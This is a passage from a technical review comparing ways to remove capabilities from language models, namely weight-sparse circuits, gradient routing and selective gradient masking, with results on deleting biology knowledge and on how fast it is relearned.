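Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few nodes as possible while holding the task loss at 0.15. A node is a small part of the model, such as one neuron or one dimension of an attention head's queries, keys or values. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the limit on weights) that predicted code equally well.

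The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double quotes. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues found that ablating only the circuit, while leaving the rest of the model running, severely impaired performance on the task. They show this in a plot without giving numbers, so the size of the effect can't be compared with the other removals. One advantage of their method over the cuts in *Circuit Condensation* is that the removal could be permanent, because it replaces each node's activity with its average over general code, which works on any input.

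Deleting a small circuit can still affect other behaviours. The two neurons and the parts of the head that handle quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses only nine. The main parts of the circuit for counting nested brackets have 283 connections. Gao and colleagues also found that only some nodes respond to a single concept across all the training data. A more precise removal might cut the nine connections and leave the neurons in place. This is possible here because each connection is a single weight, unlike in an ordinary transformer. Gao and colleagues deleted nodes, so they didn't test this.

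A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. These explanations would help someone choose which weights to delete, but a weight with a clear explanation may still serve several tasks.

The main drawback is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, for both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. Part of this inefficiency is inherent, because graphics processors multiply regular blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser also makes the model worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping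 the circuits interpretable. They say these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

They therefore also trained a weight-sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between the two models' activity. When they changed the sparse model's signal for single or double quotation marks and mapped that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. This steers a behaviour rather than removing it, but it suggests that a sparse model could help locate what to ablate in a dense one.

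### Deciding in advance where knowledge goes

With gradient routing, researchers don't have to search for a circuit, because they decide before training where the target knowledge will be stored. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). It masks gradients according to the training text, so that each kind of text changes only its assigned part of the network. The update rule is the one given earlier for retraining located weights, except that the mask m depends on the text as well as the weight.

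Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 MLP neurons for the knowledge they planned to remove. Training then follows a different rule for each kind of text:

| Training text | When the model predicts | When the model learns | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|---|
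| Labelled as forget | Uses all parameters | Discards updates to the general part | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as retain | Sets the reserved part to zero | Learns normally | General part only |
| Unlabelled | Uses all parameters | Learns normally | Both |

After training, the researchers set the reserved part to zero permanently. The rule for retain text prepares the model for this by training the general part to work alone, a step that Circuit Condensation lacks.

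The new version differs from the original in where it blocks the gradient. Take a neuron in the general part that computes h = w(1) × x and adds w(2) × h to the stream, leaving out its nonlinear function. With g for the gradient at the output, the gradients are

for w(2): g × h

for w(1): g × w(2) × x

for x: g × w(2) × w(1)

The original method sets the gradient at h to zero. This stops w(1) from learning, but it also removes the neuron's contribution to the gradients of earlier layers, and w(2) still learns from the forget text. Selective gradient masking computes all three gradients as usual and then discards only the updates to w(1) and w(2). As a result, the general part learns less from the forget text, and the rest of training is disturbed less. In the main test, the original method's final losses were about the same as those of a model a fifth of the way through training on filtered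 data.

### When the labels are incomplete

Filtering the training data is a simpler way to keep knowledge out of a model, but filters miss some of the relevant text. Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of missed text on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to remove. They deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabelled, then removed the part of the model reserved for Spanish and measured how much the rest had learned from the unlabelled text.

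With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. The percentage that leaked through fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but that range is too narrow to predict what would happen in a model thousands of times larger.

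The likely reason is that the labelled text makes the reserved part good at Spanish early on, so the model also uses that part for unlabelled Spanish text, and training on that text mostly changes the reserved part. Measurements of the gradients partly support this. Spanish text changed the reserved part much more than English text did. But it changed the general part almost as much as English text did, which the researchers say the size of the gradients alone can't explain.

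### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

The main test tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier labelled whole articles, so many articles without the biology label still contained some biology. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter, which dropped the articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

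They converted each loss into the amount of training an ordinary model would need to reach it. In the table, 99% means an ordinary model would reach that loss with 1% of the full computation. Negative figures mean the model did better than an ordinary one.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
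| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

The filtered models do better on general knowledge because they spend the same computation on less varied text. Selective gradient masking has a small penalty there, which the paper reports as 5% in some places and 6% in others. It removes more biology than either filter, leaving the equivalent of 1% of normal training, compared with 4–5% for the filters. But it harms related subjects considerably more than the weak filter does. Some of that harm is hard to avoid, since biology knowledge helps a model predict articles about medicine.

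Deleting part of a model can make certain words extremely unlikely, which raises the loss even if much of the model's knowledge remains. This could make the removal look more effective than it was, so the researchers trained a single correction for each token's score before measuring any loss. The loss on biology was still higher after this correction, and the increase was spread over many tokens. They got similar results when they repeated the experiment with military history and warfare as the target.

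### How quickly biology came back

Shilov and colleagues retrained all of each model's parameters on an equal mix of biology and other text. They measured how much biology text each model needed before its loss on biology fell to that of an ordinary model. For comparison, they used RMU, an unlearning method that retrains a few layers of a finished model.

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
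|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

The model with the deleted part took seven times as long to recover as the RMU model, and as long as a model that had never seen the biology articles. The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology articles, so recovery took roughly two thirds as much biology text as the first training. This comparison is much stronger evidence of removal than the relearning tests after circuit-guided unlearning, because it includes models that mostly lacked the knowledge to begin with.

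A model can also relearn slowly because it is worse in general. To check this, the researchers stopped training the filtered models early, when their general knowledge matched that of the model with the deleted part. The model with the deleted part still took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model. But its loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of its knowledge of biology was only superficially removed.

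### Removal or prevention

The deletion may remove biology so cleanly partly because the model never learned much of it. Before the deletion, the model in the main test had a biology loss that an ordinary model would reach with 15% of the training. One head and 64 neurons per layer apparently can't store the subject efficiently when they learn it alone. The deletion therefore only took the model from the equivalent of 15% of normal training down to 1%, because the masking had already prevented the rest.

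Shilov and colleagues tried a looser version that reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology text update some shared parameters, including the embeddings. Before the deletion, the model did as well on biology as an ordinary model given 70% of the training, and afterwards it did as well as one given 12%. This version is closer to a real removal, since the model first has the capability and then loses most of it, but it leaves more of the capability behind than either filter does. The result suggests a trade-off, at least in models this small, between how well a model learns a subject and how cleanly a researcher can delete it later.

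The deleted set spans all 16 layers and contains 16 heads and 1,024 neurons. The researchers removed it all at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether deleting one layer's share would have been enough. They could test this with little compute on the models they already have. The test would show whether knowledge that training has confined to a known set is redundant within that set.

The models were also small and too weak for tests of specific dangerous abilities, so the researchers measured loss instead. They expect that a user could restore some of the missing knowledge by putting it in the prompt, as with models trained on filtered data.

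### Moving knowledge in a finished model

Selective gradient masking normally has to start at the beginning of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts it to mixture-of-experts models that already contain the hazardous knowledge. The adapted method aims to move that knowledge into experts that the developer can remove. The attention heads, embeddings and any experts that process every token stay frozen. Hazardous text updates only the removable experts, and general text updates only the original ones. Both kinds of text also update the router, which can't select the removable experts on general text.

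The method's weak point is that knowledge may remain in the original experts. According to the paper, this knowledge should decay because training on general text no longer supports it. But no term in the update rule directly removes it, and the frozen attention heads may hold some of it too. The most informative test would be to measure relearning after deleting the new experts, because until then, knowledge copied into them could look the same as knowledge moved into them.

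### Comparing the three approaches

| | Circuit Condensation | Weight-sparse training | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | A finished model and matched prompts for one behaviour | Nothing about the capability | The subject to remove, and labels for much of its text |
| What the researcher can cut | 3 to about 2,000 edges | A few neurons and attention dimensions, found by a search | Heads and neurons reserved in every layer |
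| Cost before the cut | 9% higher perplexity on Wikipedia text | 100–1,000 times the computation | A weaker grasp of the target subject |
| Known effect of the cut on other abilities | Not measured | Not reported in figures | 5% on general knowledge and 38% on related subjects, in training compute (includes the cost of masking) |
| Relearning test | None | None | Similar to filtered data |

The methods also suit different capabilities. Gradient routing needs text that someone can label by subject, which is feasible for biology but not for IOI or induction, because predicting ordinary text of all kinds uses those skills. Circuit Condensation works on narrow skills like these, but it needs matched prompts with one right answer each, which a broad subject like biology doesn't provide. Weight-sparse training avoids both requirements by postponing the choice of target, but its drawbacks affect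 every part of the model.

For models that are already trained, only Circuit Condensation has published results relevant to ablation, and they don't yet show that it removes a capability with less harm to other tasks. A direct test would condense a behaviour, ablate its circuit by replacing the circuit's activations with their averages, and compare the result with ablating the ordinary circuit in the original model. Both ablations should leave the same accuracy on the target behaviour, so that any difference in harm to other tasks comes from the condensation. The comparison should also include the harm the adapter did before the ablation.
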